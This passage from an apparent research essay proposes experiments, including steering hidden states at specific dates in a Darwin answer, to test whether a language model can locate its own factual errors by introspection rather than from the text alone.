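A more direct experiment would change the hidden states at particular words without changing the text. Researchers would use the model's own answers to find a direction in its hidden states that separates wrong dates from right ones. In the Darwin answer, they would subtract that direction at "1839" and add it at "1831". They would stop changing the hidden states before asking which date was wrong, so that the intervention couldn't affect how the model processed the question.

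If the model flagged 1839 before the intervention and 1831 after it, the flag would depend on the model's internal state and not just on the text. An outside model reading the same text should give the same answer both times.

The researchers would still have to rule out leakage, since the change might only make the model more likely to write "1831". They could ask the model which date is right. It would answer "1831" again if the change only promoted that word, and "1839" if the change signaled an error. They should also ask when the voyage began and ended, to check that the change hadn't altered the dates the model remembers.

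This experiment would need to be combined with the other tests, because each removes a different explanation:

| Test | Result needed | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Within-answer AUROC, comparing dates only with dates | The model's flags or stated confidence separate wrong dates from right ones | The model recognizes bad answers or types of words that are often wrong |
| The same step in different attempts | Wrong versions get higher error scores | The model reacts to how hard the step is |
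| The proposed location test with outside models | The author's scores add more than another reader's | Any equally able reader could find the error from the text |
| Hidden states measured before the question | The report agrees with the earlier state at the same date | The question created the doubt |
| Hidden states changed at one date, with the text fixed | The flag moves to or from that date | The report depends only on the text |
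| Random changes with an equal effect on the model's output | The flag moves much less | Any disturbance would move the flag |

Together, these results would be strong evidence that a model can locate its errors by introspection, provided that the mistakes were its own and it rarely flagged anything in correct answers. None of the four studies tested whether a model could locate an error in its own text.

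Partial success would support a narrower claim. If changing the hidden states moved the flag, but the model found its own errors no better than outside models did, the model would be using its internal state to find errors, but that state might contain only what any reader could work out from the text. If the model had an advantage over outside models but the flag didn't move, the researchers might have changed the wrong direction, since a probe can find a pattern that merely accompanies errors. They would have evidence of privileged access but wouldn't know which internal signal the model was using.
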